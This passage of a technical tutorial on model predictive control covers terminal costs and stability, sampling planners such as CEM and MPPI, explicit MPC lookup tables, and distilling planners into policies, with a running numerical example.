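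The same comparison shows why the two-step controller without a terminal cost fails. Its plan from x = 1 costs 3, and the first step accounts for 2 of that, leaving 1. The rest of the old plan takes the state to 2, where any further step costs at least 4. The candidate therefore costs at least 5, and the old plan has no terminal cost to offset the added step.

Engineers call a function like V a *Lyapunov function*. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a mechanical system, which friction reduces until the system comes to rest. A full proof of stability must also show that V is small near the target, so that a plant that starts near the target stays near it.

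The proof also limits the total cost, which Grüne shows is never more than the cost of the first plan under these terminal conditions. Without them there is no such limit. In the table, the three-step controller plans a cost of 4, but its actual cost is 4.333.

Control theorists still use this argument for new designs. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) applies it to controllers that predict directly from recorded data, without first identifying a model. These controllers can always find a plan because an extra variable absorbs any mismatch with the data, so the shifted plan is used only to compare the costs of successive steps.

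### Recursive feasibility

The candidate plan also shows that the controller will always have an allowed plan. Dennstädt (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance*, distinguishes two requirements. *Initial feasibility* means that an allowed plan exists when the controller starts. *Recursive feasibility* means that if an allowed plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step.

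A controller without a terminal set can lack recursive feasibility. Suppose the standard example's input must stay between −1 and 1 and its state between −2 and 2. At x = 1.4, a one-step planner detects no problem, because the input −1 leads to 1.8, which is within the limit. But from 1.8, even the input −1 leads to 2.6, so no allowed plan exists. From any start above 1, the state eventually exceeds 2 whatever the controller does, because the next state is at least 2x − 1, which is larger than x.

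The range from −1 to 1 works as a terminal set because the input u = −x keeps the state where it is. A region is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the state inside. With this terminal set, the search finds immediately that 1.4 has no allowed plan, and from any start inside the range it finds an allowed plan at every step.

*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, recommends a large terminal set because a small one reduces the number of states the controller can start from. The simplest choice is to make every plan end exactly at the target. In the standard example, this limits the starting state to at most 0.5 for a one-step plan, 0.75 for a two-step plan and 0.875 for a three-step plan.

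However, the largest set doesn't give stability. At x = 1, the only input that keeps the state inside the range is −1, which holds the state at 1 and costs 2 per step forever, so no finite terminal cost can satisfy the inequality there. The smaller range from −0.618 to 0.618 works with E = 4.236x², because the policy u = −1.618x stays within the input limit throughout that range. Three-step plans can reach it from any start between −0.952 and 0.952, so using the smaller set excludes few starting states.

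All of this depends on the plant reaching the predicted next state. Rawlings and colleagues warn that a disturbance, a model error or a poor estimate of the state can push the plant to a state from which no allowed plan exists.

### Stability from a long horizon

A terminal set also makes the search harder, because it limits the states as well as the inputs. Rawlings and colleagues describe a way to avoid this constraint by keeping the terminal cost but multiplying it by a large factor. If the best plan from the starting state has a low enough cost, it then ends in the terminal set without the search having to enforce this.

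It is also possible to drop both the terminal set and the terminal cost and use a longer horizon. The cost of the best plan then no longer has to fall by the full stage cost at each step, but Grüne shows that the plant still settles if it falls by at least some fixed fraction α of the stage cost. To estimate α, Grüne uses numbers γ₁, γ₂ and so on, where γₙ is the largest ratio between the cost of the best n-step plan from a state and the cheapest single step from the same state. With A for the product γ₂ · … · γ_N and B for the product (γ₂ − 1) · … · (γ_N − 1), the estimate is

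α = 1 − (γ_N − 1) · B / (A − B)

In the standard example the minimum stage cost is x², so the ratios are the multiples 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and so on from Bellman's recursion. For N = 2 this gives A = 3, B = 2 and α = −3, which guarantees nothing. The estimate first becomes positive at N = 6, where it is 0.08. The plant settles from N = 3 onward, so the test requires a horizon twice as long as necessary.

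The test's guarantee on cost is even looser. It bounds the total cost by the best possible cost divided by α, which is about 13 times the best at N = 6 and 1.4 times at N = 10. The actual controller is within 0.05% of the best at N = 4. This looseness is expected because the test uses no information about the plant except the ratios.

Designers can also trade the horizon against the terminal cost. *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves stability for linear plants with random disturbances under either of two sets of conditions, one allowing a shorter horizon and the other a weaker terminal cost.

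Dennstädt's own design, *funnel MPC*, needs neither terminal conditions nor a long horizon. It aims to keep a plant's output within a set distance of a moving reference, and its stage cost penalizes errors that approach the edge of the allowed band. Dennstädt proves initial and recursive feasibility for a class of nonlinear plants.

### Why the search need not find the best plan

For nonlinear models, the search often has no guarantee of finding the best plan and may stop at a poor one, like the plan that leaves the cart halfway between the two docks. But the stability proof doesn't require the best plan, only a new plan whose cost is no higher than that of the old plan shifted by one step and extended by a safe input.

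*Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021) describes *suboptimal MPC*, in which the controller stores the shifted plan as a *warm start* and the search must return an allowed plan that is at least as good. If the search runs out of time, the controller can use the warm start itself.

The controller now acts on the stored plan as well as the state, so it may respond differently to the same state on two occasions. Strictly speaking, it is no longer a policy. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) treats the state and the stored plan (the warm start) as one larger state and proves stability for the pair. The proof also has to relate the stored plan to the state, because a bad plan could drive a plant that is almost at its target far away before bringing it back.

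The standard example shows how much freedom this leaves the search. With N = 1 and E = 5x², the warm start is the safe input −2x, which has cost 5x². An input of −kx has no higher cost if 1 + k² + 5(2 − k)² ≤ 5, which holds for every k from 4/3 to 2. The closed-loop factor 2 − k then lies between 0 and 2/3, so the state would shrink by at least a third at every step even if the search picked k at random from this range each time.

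## Planning by sampling: random shooting, the cross-entropy method and MPPI

The stability proof only requires a new plan that is no worse than the old one, so a planner can search for one by drawing input sequences at random, simulating each in the model and adding up its costs. This needs no derivatives, so the model can be a physics simulator in which a robot's feet strike the ground, and the cost can jump by a million units at the edge of an obstacle. The simulations are also independent, so a graphics processor can run thousands at once.

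### Random shooting

The simplest planner of this type works like this:

1. Draw M input sequences at random.
2. Simulate each from the measured state and compute its total cost J.
3. Apply the first input of the cheapest sequence, discard the rest and start again from the next measurement.

The off-road vehicle's search follows this pattern. Its weakness, as Honda (2025) points out in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, is that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs to choose. With two possible steering rates at each of sixteen steps, there are 65,536 combinations, and the vehicle's 204,288 candidates would be enough to try them all. With three rates there are 43 million combinations, which is too many.

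The standard example is small enough to do by hand. Take a horizon of two with no terminal cost, start at x = 1 and fix the second input at 0, its best value. A first input u then gives a total cost of

1 + u² + (2 + u)² = 3 + 2(u + 1)²

so the best choice is −1, at a cost of 3. Suppose the planner draws −1.5, −0.5 and 0. Their costs are 3.5, 3.5 and 5, and random shooting returns one of the first two.

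### The cross-entropy method

Random shooting learns nothing from the candidates it rejects. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, uses the scores to decide where to draw next. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, describe the standard version:

1. Choose a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over input sequences, with a mean and a spread for each input.
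2. Draw candidates from it, simulate them and compute their costs.
3. Keep the best few, called the *elite*, for example 10 out of 100.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread are those of the elite.
5. Repeat from step 2 a few times, then apply the first input of the best sequence in the last elite. Some versions use the mean of the final distribution instead.

With the three draws above and an elite of two, the new mean is −1 and the new spread is 0.5. The mean equals the best input only because the two elite draws happened to fall at equal distances on either side of it.

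The spread can also shrink too early, leaving the search stuck around a mediocre plan. According to *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions* (2026), many implementations therefore move the mean only part of the way toward the elite. Another common improvement is to warm-start the search from the last plan. A version called iCEM also keeps some of the last elite and draws inputs that vary smoothly over time. Walker's group replaced the random draws with a precomputed, evenly spaced pattern. On two simulated tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart, this gave lower costs and smoother inputs than iCEM, especially with few samples.

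### MPPI

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses every candidate. Williams and colleagues drove their one-fifth-scale car with it, and Honda describes it as the most widely used method of its family. Each round has five steps:

1. Shift the last plan by one step and add random Gaussian noise to it M times, which gives M candidates.
2. Simulate each candidate and compute its cost J.
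3. Give each candidate the weight exp(−J/λ), then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Average the candidates, input by input, using these weights. The average is the new plan.
5. Apply its first input and keep the plan for the next round.

The number λ is called the *temperature*. A candidate that costs λ more than another gets about 37% of its weight.

In the example, let λ = 1. The input 0 costs 1.5 more than each of the other two draws, so its weight is e^(−1.5) = 0.22 times theirs. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The weighted average of the inputs is −0.90, which costs 3.02, less than any candidate.

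| Planner | Weights on −1.5, −0.5 and 0 | First input | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 1, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| CEM, one round, using the mean | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −1 | 3 |
| MPPI, λ = 1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | −0.90 | 3.02 |
| MPPI, very large λ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.67 | 3.22 |

At very low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest-cost candidate, and MPPI becomes random shooting. Even on this plant, the weighted average can have a higher cost than the best candidate. If the draws are −1 and 0, the average is −0.88 and its cost is 3.03, compared with 3 for the first draw.

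### Expected cost plus λ times divergence

The exponential weights are the solution to an optimization problem in their own right. Call the distribution that the candidates come from the *prior* p. For any other distribution q over input sequences, consider

(expected cost under q) + λ · KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from p and is zero only if they are the same. The sum therefore penalizes q for differing from the prior, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

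If the three draws are the whole prior, with probability 1/3 each, staying with the prior has an expected cost of 4 and no divergence, for a total of 4. Putting all the probability on −1.5 lowers the expected cost to 3.5, but the divergence is ln 3, so the total is 4.60. MPPI's weights have an expected cost of 3.65 and a divergence of 0.15, for a total of 3.80.

No other weights have a lower total. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, derive this from an identity that works much like the completed square for the linear controller. If q* is the distribution with MPPI's weights and Z is the average of exp(−J/λ) under the prior, then for every q

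expected cost + λ · KL(q ‖ p) = −λ ln Z + λ · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and here it equals 3.80. The second term is never negative and is zero only at q*.

The plant needs a single input sequence, but q* is a distribution over many. MPPI approximates q* by the closest Gaussian with the same spread as its sampling distribution. That Gaussian has the same mean as q*, which is why MPPI averages its samples. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026) stress in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* that this mean need not minimize the original cost, although q* minimizes the combined cost.

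The gap remains even with unlimited samples. If the planner draws the first input from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ = 1, the average converges to −0.8, because the cost pulls it toward −1 four times as strongly as the Gaussian pulls it toward 0. At λ = 0.1 the cost pulls forty times as strongly, and the average is −0.976.

Starting from the last plan usually reduces this gap, because it centres the prior near a good plan. It does not help in this example, because the second input of every plan is 0, and after the shift this becomes the centre for the next first input. The controller therefore applies −0.8x at every step, and the state grows by 20% per step, whereas the exact two-step planner held it constant.

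The prior can also change which route is best. Honda repeats an analogy by Kappen, who introduced path integral control in 2005. A sober spider that wants to cross a pond takes the narrow bridge, but a drunk one does better to walk around, because its legs add a lot of noise to any plan.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a tree. Passing it one metre to the left or right costs 1, and passing within half a metre is a collision that costs a million. If the planner has sampled one route on each side, both get a weight of one half, and their average goes straight into the tree. Lowering the temperature doesn't help because the costs are equal.

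If the right-hand route has a cost of 1.5, then at λ = 1 the averaged path passes 0.24 metres to the left of the tree's centre, so the vehicle still hits the tree. At λ = 0.1 the left-hand route gets more than 99% of the weight, and the vehicle passes 0.99 metres to the left of the centre.

Averaging plans is safe when the cost is a convex function of the plan, as in the standard example, because the cost of the average plan is then at most the average of the plans' costs. An obstacle breaks this property, because the average of two good routes around it can hit the obstacle.

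MPPI's plan may run straight through an obstacle, as *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) explains, but the robot carries out only the plan's first input. As the robot gets closer, random differences shift the weights toward passing on one side, an effect called symmetry breaking. The theory behind MPPI assumes that the robot's actions are noisy. Under that assumption, driving straight ahead for a while is optimal, because noise may push the robot to one side without any control effort. Honda calls this delayed decision-making and warns that it can be dangerous when obstacles move.

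The alternative is to keep the two routes apart. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization*, replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of two and compared them on a simulated car among obstacles. With one update per action, the planner with a single Gaussian rejected 56% of its sampled routes as infeasible and the mixture rejected 51%. With five updates, both rejected about 46%, so the second Gaussian made little difference. The mixture had a clearer advantage in another run, where an obstacle grew after both planners had begun by favouring the route to its right. The mixture had kept some weight on the left-hand route and switched to it, but the single Gaussian stayed with the right.

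The planner in *Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (2026) averages the candidates when several have substantial weight and moves toward the best one when a single candidate dominates.

### Has MPPI selected its output?

Random shooting is selection in Demski's sense, because it outputs one of the options it has scored. MPPI also scores options, but the −0.90 in the example was not one of them.

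The averaged input still looks well optimized by the measure Demski started from, the size of the target a process hits. If first inputs are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1, about 24% have a cost of 3.5 or less, as the best candidates do, and only about 5% have a cost of 3.02 or less, as the averaged input does. Random shooting would need about twenty draws to match the result of averaging three samples.

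MPPI's last step is more accurately called estimation than selection. Although q* is the best distribution, MPPI doesn't find it by trying out distributions and comparing them. A formula gives q*, as the Riccati recursion gives the best gain, and the samples are used only to estimate its mean. This matters in practice because an averaged plan, unlike a selected one, has no simulated cost. If some sampled plans pass a tree on the left and others on the right, their average may run into it.

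A planner can close this gap by running one more simulation to score the average as well. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (Schramm, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) does this on the Go2, a four-legged robot. The planner updates its search by MPPI averaging, but the robot always follows the lowest-cost motion that has been simulated.

Their careful design also keeps the number of samples low. The planner simulates 30 candidate motions in each of three rounds, which takes 20 to 30 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. DIAL-MPC, an earlier method for legged robots, uses 2,048 to 4,096 samples and a graphics processor. Schramm's team reduces the number of unknowns by describing each joint's motion with a few control points on a smooth curve, and a simple feedback loop turns the result into motor torques. The random noise is smaller for the inputs the robot is about to apply,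 and it shrinks from round to round. Because the robot keeps moving during the computation, the planner first predicts where the robot will be when the computation ends and plans from there. The real robot walked, and jumped to a height of 0.55 metres, without a prescribed gait or order of footfalls.

The planner always includes the previous plan, shifted by one step, among the candidates, so the new plan is never worse in the model than the shifted old one. This is the main condition in the proof for suboptimal MPC. The proof doesn't carry over completely, because the planner fills the final step by repeating an input, which isn't guaranteed to be safe.

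Unstable plants make sampling harder. In the standard example, every random error doubles at each step, so over a long horizon most candidates are useless. If each simulation uses the policy u = −1.618x plus noise, the errors shrink instead. Honda describes several planners that guide their samples with simple feedback controllers like this one. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a test on a real H1 humanoid robot in which plain MPPI's inputs were so noisy that the robot crashed. A planner with feedback in its sampling, using 32 samples per update, walked the robot across a room and placed a cylinder in a cart.

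### What repeated averaging converges to

A planner can also run the MPPI update several times before it acts, each time drawing around the latest average. Until recently little theory existed on what this converges to. Fazlyab's group shows that with unlimited samples each update is one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves downhill. The function it descends is the *free energy*, −λ ln Z, seen as a function of the mean μ of the draws. It is a smoothed version of the cost, and it has a slope even where the cost itself jumps. With Σ for the variance of the draws, the step is

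μ(next) = μ − (Σ/λ) · (slope of the free energy at μ)

In the standard example with λ = 1 and a spread of 1, the free energy is 0.4(μ + 1)² plus a constant. Its slope at μ = 0 is 0.8, so the step moves μ to −0.8, the average found above. The next two steps move it to −0.96 and −0.992.

In a simulation of a car driving at constant speed among obstacles, the average cost was 26.14 with one update per action, 23.98 with five and 23.85 with ten. Most of the improvement came by the fifth update, and ten updates took almost three times as long as one. These averages are over only three random seeds.

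Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee that the free energy falls at every step if the variance of the draws is at least a twelfth of the squared diameter of the set of allowed plans. In their paper on mixtures, they show that MPPI is a case of expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a distribution when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part is the input sequence, and the "observation" is that the sequence was optimal, an event whose probability falls exponentially with cost. Each update reweights the draws and then refits the distribution to them. Known theorems about expectation–maximization then imply that every exact update improves the fit until it stops changing, with no condition on the spread of the draws. Close to the solution, each update multiplies the error by the variance of the reweighted draws divided by that of the original ones. In the standard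 example this ratio is 1/5, which matches the sequence −0.8, −0.96, −0.992.

Neither result rules out a poor stopping point. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, give a cost with its lowest point at 0 and a second, shallower valley at 3. Starting from 4 with a spread of 0.35, the updates end in the shallower valley at all three temperatures tested. With a spread of 1, they end up near 0.

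They prove that this holds whenever one plan is best and clearly better than any plan far from it. From any starting distance, the exact updates then converge close to that plan if the temperature is low enough. A low temperature helps because a rare draw in the deep valley then outweighs all the draws in the shallow one. The theorem doesn't apply when two routes around a tree are equally good, because neither is the single best plan.

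### The price of a low temperature

Real planners have a limited number of samples, and a low temperature wastes them. When one candidate has nearly all the weight, the others contribute almost nothing to the average. Engineers measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. In the standard example, with draws centered on 0 and a spread of 1, 100 samples have an effective sample size of about 42 at λ = 1 and about 4 at λ = 0.01.

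Lei and colleagues bound the distance between the average of M samples and the average of infinitely many. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

4u · √(mN / (Mδ)) · exp(C² / (2λ²))

where u is the input limit, m is the number of inputs per step, N is the horizon and C is the highest cost of any allowed plan. Four times as many samples halve the error. The last factor is the expensive one. To cancel it, the number of samples has to grow by a factor of 2.7 if λ = C, by 55 if λ = C/2 and by 8.9 million if λ = C/4.

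This worst-case bound is loose. Costs are never negative, so no weight exceeds 1, and an intermediate step in their proof implies that exp(C/(2λ)) is also a valid last factor. At λ = C/4, the number of samples then has to grow by a factor of 55 instead of 8.9 million.

Their simulations of a four-jointed arm in a narrow passage agree with the general pattern. Between 500 and 50,000 samples, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Lowering the temperature generally increased the error with 5,000 samples but reduced it with unlimited samples. A designer therefore must balance the bias of a high temperature against the noise of a low one. A prior centred on a good plan reduces both.

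Fiedler and Borghi calculate how many samples are enough to get within a given distance of the best plan. For a smooth valley, the number grows as one over the permitted error, raised to the power of the number of inputs, so halving the error for a plan of sixteen inputs multiplies the number of samples by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Starting the search two spreads from the best plan multiplies it by 7, and starting five spreads away multiplies it by 268,000. These numbers are sufficient, but the result on the Go2 suggests that they are far more than necessary. The growth in these numbers still explains why so much practical work goes into reducing the number of unknowns and improving the starting plan, which some systems do with a learned policy.

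### Stability with a random planner

A good plan at every step doesn't guarantee a stable plant, as the two-step controller showed. Honda's survey listed closed-loop stability as an open problem for sampling-based planners, and in 2026 several groups proved partial results.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, study linear plants with quadratic costs and no constraints. They use the infinite-horizon value function as the terminal cost, so the exact planner is the optimal linear controller for any horizon, and MPPI is that controller plus an error. Part of the error comes from the temperature, and drawing more samples does not remove it.

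The standard example shows how large that part can be. With a one-step horizon, a terminal cost of 4.236x² and draws around 0 with a spread of 1, the gain with unlimited samples is 1.618 · 10.47/(10.47 + λ). At λ = 1 the gain is 1.48, and the state shrinks by almost half at each step. Above λ = 6.5 the gain drops below 1 and the state grows.

The rest of the error comes from having finitely many samples. It persists even at the target, where the right input is zero but the average of random draws is not, so the state hovers nearby instead of settling there. Yoon and Kim prove that with enough samples the expected distance from the target shrinks exponentially to a small nonzero level, and they give a formula for how many samples are enough.

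Lei and colleagues cover nonlinear plants with limited inputs, without a terminal set. They rely on a long horizon, as in Grüne's argument, but reach a weaker conclusion. For any bounded set of starting states and any probability below 1, the designer can choose a long enough horizon, then a low enough temperature and then enough samples so that, with at least that probability, the state reaches a small region around the target within a fixed time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the state stays there, because the planner draws new random samples at every step and will eventually draw a bad set.

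In *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), Yoon and Kim instead assume that the exact planner already stabilizes the nonlinear plant with some margin, so that any two paths under it move closer together. If MPPI's error fits within this margin, the plant stays in a bounded region for a chosen length of time with high probability, and its expected distance from the target shrinks to a level that depends on the samples, the temperature and the disturbances. They call this an inheritance theorem because MPPI inherits a guarantee that the exact planner must already have. The designer still has to find such a planner, and the terminal costs described in the previous section are one way to do it.

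## Replacing online search with stored computation

Every planner described so far searches again at each time step, although the problem barely changes from one step to the next. Designers can do much of this work in advance and store the result. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the use of a model at the moment of action *decision-time planning*. In *background planning*, an agent uses its model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. Stored results make a controller faster, but some make it less accurate.

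### A table that covers every state

The standard example has a horizon of two, no terminal cost and inputs limited to between −1 and 1. Without the limit, the best first input is −x. When x is above 1, that input is not allowed, and the best allowed input is −1. When x is below −1, the best allowed input is 1. The controller can therefore be stored as a table with three rows, one for each range of x.

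| State | First input |
|---|---|
| x below −1 | 1 |
| x between −1 and 1 | −x |
| x above 1 | −1 |

This controller finds the region that contains the measured state and applies that region's formula, without searching. It produces exactly the same inputs as the two-step planner, so it has the same fault of never moving the state closer to zero in the middle region.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) gives an algorithm for computing such a policy for linear plants with limits and a quadratic cost, and proves that the policy is continuous and piecewise linear. To see why, suppose you know which limits the best plan reaches. The remaining inputs then minimize a quadratic function, and setting its derivatives to zero gives linear equations, so the plan is a linear function of the state. Each region of the table contains the states whose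 best plans reach the same limits.

Engineers call this method *explicit MPC*. *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws* (Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar, 2010) describes the result as a lookup table of linear gains and cites a chip design with about 20,000 logic gates that evaluates such a table in about a microsecond. In a lecture example from the Automatic Control Laboratory, evaluating the table takes 145 nanoseconds, compared with about 59 microseconds for a commercial optimizer. *Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Bemporad, 2019) adds that designers can calculate the longest possible lookup time beforehand, which helps when a controller must meet a deadline at every step.

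The drawback is the size of the table, which grows with the horizon. In the standard example, a horizon of three gives a plan with five regions, because the first input reaches its limit at x = ±2/3 and the second at x = ±1. A horizon of four gives seven regions. The controller applies only the first input, which is the same in every region on a given side of the middle one, so merging those regions leaves three rows.

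Storing the control law is less convenient for larger plants. At each step of a plan, an input can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so one input over ten steps allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Most of these never occur, but *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) reports that the number of regions grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. The number of regions is also hard to predict. *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Jones and Zeilinger) shows a problem with two state variables and one input that has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending only on how heavily the cost function penalizes the input.

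Nonlinear plants are harder still. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) approximates a learned nonlinear model with many linear pieces and solves a separate problem for each. Dividing the range of every variable into ten segments gives up to 10^(n + mN) pieces, where n is the number of state variables, m the number of inputs and N the number of steps in the horizon. With two state variables, one input and ten steps, there can be up to 10¹² pieces.

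### Compressing the table into a network

Karg and Lucia replace the table with a neural network made of rectifier units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units reproduce the three-region table exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1)

Networks of this kind can provably represent any explicit MPC policy for a linear plant with a quadratic cost. Depth saves memory because the number of regions a network can represent grows exponentially with its number of layers, while its memory grows only linearly.

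To train a neural network to replace the online search, designers solve the MPC problem for many randomly chosen states and fit the network to the resulting first inputs. The fit is imperfect, so applying the network's output may violate a limit. If only the inputs have limits, the controller can clip the output. If the state has limits too, the controller can apply the nearest allowed input that keeps the next state in a control invariant set. Finding that input is also an optimization problem, but often a much smaller one than the original because it covers a single step.

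A control invariant set can be hard to compute, so they also propose a statistical test. The designer simulates the controller from many random starting states and counts the runs that break a limit. By a standard inequality, about 26,500 runs without a violation give 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. This guarantee holds only if the simulator is accurate and the starting states are drawn the same way as in the test.

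### Why a short search repairs a bad terminal cost

A designer who cannot store the whole policy can store an estimate of the value function, use it as the terminal cost and search only a step or two ahead. In the earlier example, one step of search removed nearly all the excess cost of the crude policy u = −2x. Bertsekas explains this by showing that one-step lookahead is a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

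In the standard example, take βx² as the terminal cost. The true value is β = 4.236. One-step lookahead gives the gain K = 2β/(1 + β) and the closed-loop factor 2/(1 + β). Running the resulting policy forever costs Cx², where

C = 1 + K² + (2 − K)² · C

The first two terms are the cost of the present step, and the last is the cost from the next state onward.

| Stored β | Error in β | Gain K | Closed-loop factor | Cost C of the policy | Excess over 4.236 |
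|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.333 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.238 | 0.002 |

Between the last two rows, the error in β shrinks by a factor of about five and the excess cost by a factor of about 48.

1. The true β solves the equation β = F(β), with F(β) = 1 + 4β/(1 + β). This is the Bellman equation for the plant.
2. For any fixed gain K, the cost of one step plus the terminal cost is 1 + K² + (2 − K)²β. Plotted against β, this is a straight line.
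3. The search picks the gain with the lowest cost, so the curve F is the lower edge of all these lines. The line for the gain picked at a particular β touches F there and lies above it elsewhere, so it is the tangent.
4. The policy's true cost C is the point where this line gives back the value put into it.
5. Newton's method replaces a curve by its tangent and solves the easier equation, which gives the same C.

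At β = 3, F is 4 and its slope is 0.25. The tangent equation is C = 4 + 0.25(C − 3), so C = 4.333, as in the table. Close to a solution, each Newton step leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous error, so a rough terminal cost can still give an excellent policy.

Rollout, which uses the cost of an existing policy as the terminal cost, is therefore also a Newton step. Repeating it is called *policy iteration*. Starting from u = −2x, the costs are 5, 4.25 and 4.236074, so two rounds reduce the excess over the optimal cost from 0.76 to 0.000006. Kleinman proved this fast convergence for linear plants in continuous time in 1968 and credited the one-variable version to Bellman and Kalaba.

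Newton's method can also fail if it starts too far from the solution. At β = 0.5 the slope of F is 1.78, and the tangent equation gives C = −1.86, which is impossible because the cost can't be negative. The controller then multiplies the state by 1.33 at every step. Bertsekas calls the values of β that give a stable policy the *region of stability*, which here is β > 1. A longer search enlarges this region. Two-step lookahead first replaces β by F(β) and then takes the Newton step. Since F(β) is above 1 for every positive β, any positive terminal cost gives a stable policy.

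Only the first step of the lookahead acts as the Newton step, so designers can approximate the later steps crudely. Suppose a two-step planner has the correct terminal cost but always plans the crude input −2x for its second step. Its policy costs 4.25x², which is 0.014x² above the optimum. Using the crude input for the first step instead costs 5x², which is 0.76x² above the optimum. Bertsekas recommends simplifying the later steps and using the saved time for a longer lookahead. He criticizes Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses to explore moves, because it often discards options at the first step.

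Bertsekas argues that the Newton interpretation also holds for nonlinear plants, discrete choices and random disturbances. But in those cases the region of stability cannot be read from a curve. If a trained terminal cost lies outside that region, one-step lookahead is likely to fail, and the remedies are a more powerful network or a longer search.

### AlphaZero and TD-Gammon as planning controllers

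Bertsekas compares the depth of AlphaZero's search to the MPC horizon, and the neural network that evaluates positions to the terminal cost. But AlphaZero plans against an opponent, whereas an ordinary MPC model predicts a single next state.

AlphaZero's training produces a position evaluator and a player that can pick a move instantly. That player's moves are too inaccurate to use directly, so the program searches many moves ahead, which makes it much stronger than the instant player.

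Every roll of the dice multiplies the possibilities in backgammon, so TD-Gammon searches only one or two moves ahead. To compensate, its 1996 version uses rollout, which plays many simulated games from a position, choosing moves with a simple one-step player, and averages the scores. Rollout made the program much stronger.

Bertsekas concludes that search during play largely determines the quality of these programs and that training is secondary. The Newton argument supports this when the evaluator is already reasonably good. But he also mentions a grandmaster-level chess program that looks only one move ahead, using a position evaluator with 270 million parameters, so enough training can replace much of the search. His comparison also gives little evidence of how good a stored policy could become if it were trained specifically to play without search.

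### Training a policy to imitate the planner

A designer can also run a slow planner many times in advance and train a network to reproduce its choices. This is called *distillation*, or *amortization*, because the planning computation is done in advance and spread over all later uses. Reiter and colleagues treat imitation of an MPC expert as one of the main ways to combine MPC with reinforcement learning. *WPT* (2025) applies the idea to driving. During training, a learned model of the surroundings guides a teacher policy, and a small student learns to match the teacher's plans and their scores. After training, the student drives without the teacher or the model.

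Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, studied the relation between planner and policy on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a small humanoid called OP3 with 20 joints. In the hardest task, the robot had to reach a series of target poses. They first gave the planner a perfect model and 2,000 candidate action sequences drawn at random around zero. On OP3 it scored about 10, no better than random actions alone, while a well-trained agent scored about 730. They then drew the candidates from a *proposal*, a policy trained on a successful agent's recorded movements without information about the current target. The proposal alone scored 36 and planning with it scored up to 178, so search became useful only once it could draw on stored experience.

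Next, they trained a proposal policy from scratch while the planner chose half of the robot's actions. The planner collected better experience, but a policy that learned from it by reinforcement learning alone did no better when acting on its own than a policy trained without any planning. They suspect that the planner's actions differed too much from the policy's own. When they also trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions, it could replace the planner "without any loss of performance". The planner helped little on simple walking tasks.

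### How much planning online still adds

He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, found a larger difference between planner and policy. A robot hand must turn a cube to a requested orientation. A person first plays with the cube through a glove for some minutes, with no goal, and a network called the play policy learns to imitate this play. The play policy then plays by itself for hours, and a second model is trained on the recordings to predict how the cube will move. To reach a goal, the planner draws 1,024 candidate movements from the play policy, simulates them in the learned model, carries out the first part of the best one and plans again.

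He and colleagues distilled this planner by running it entirely inside the learned model, with 24 goals for each of 54,000 recorded states. The table gives the share of 128 simulated trials in which each controller came within a given angle of the goal (0.4 radians is about 23 degrees).

| Controller | Within 0.4 rad | Within 0.6 rad | Within 0.8 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play policy without a goal | 15.6% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
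| Distilled policy | 40.6% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
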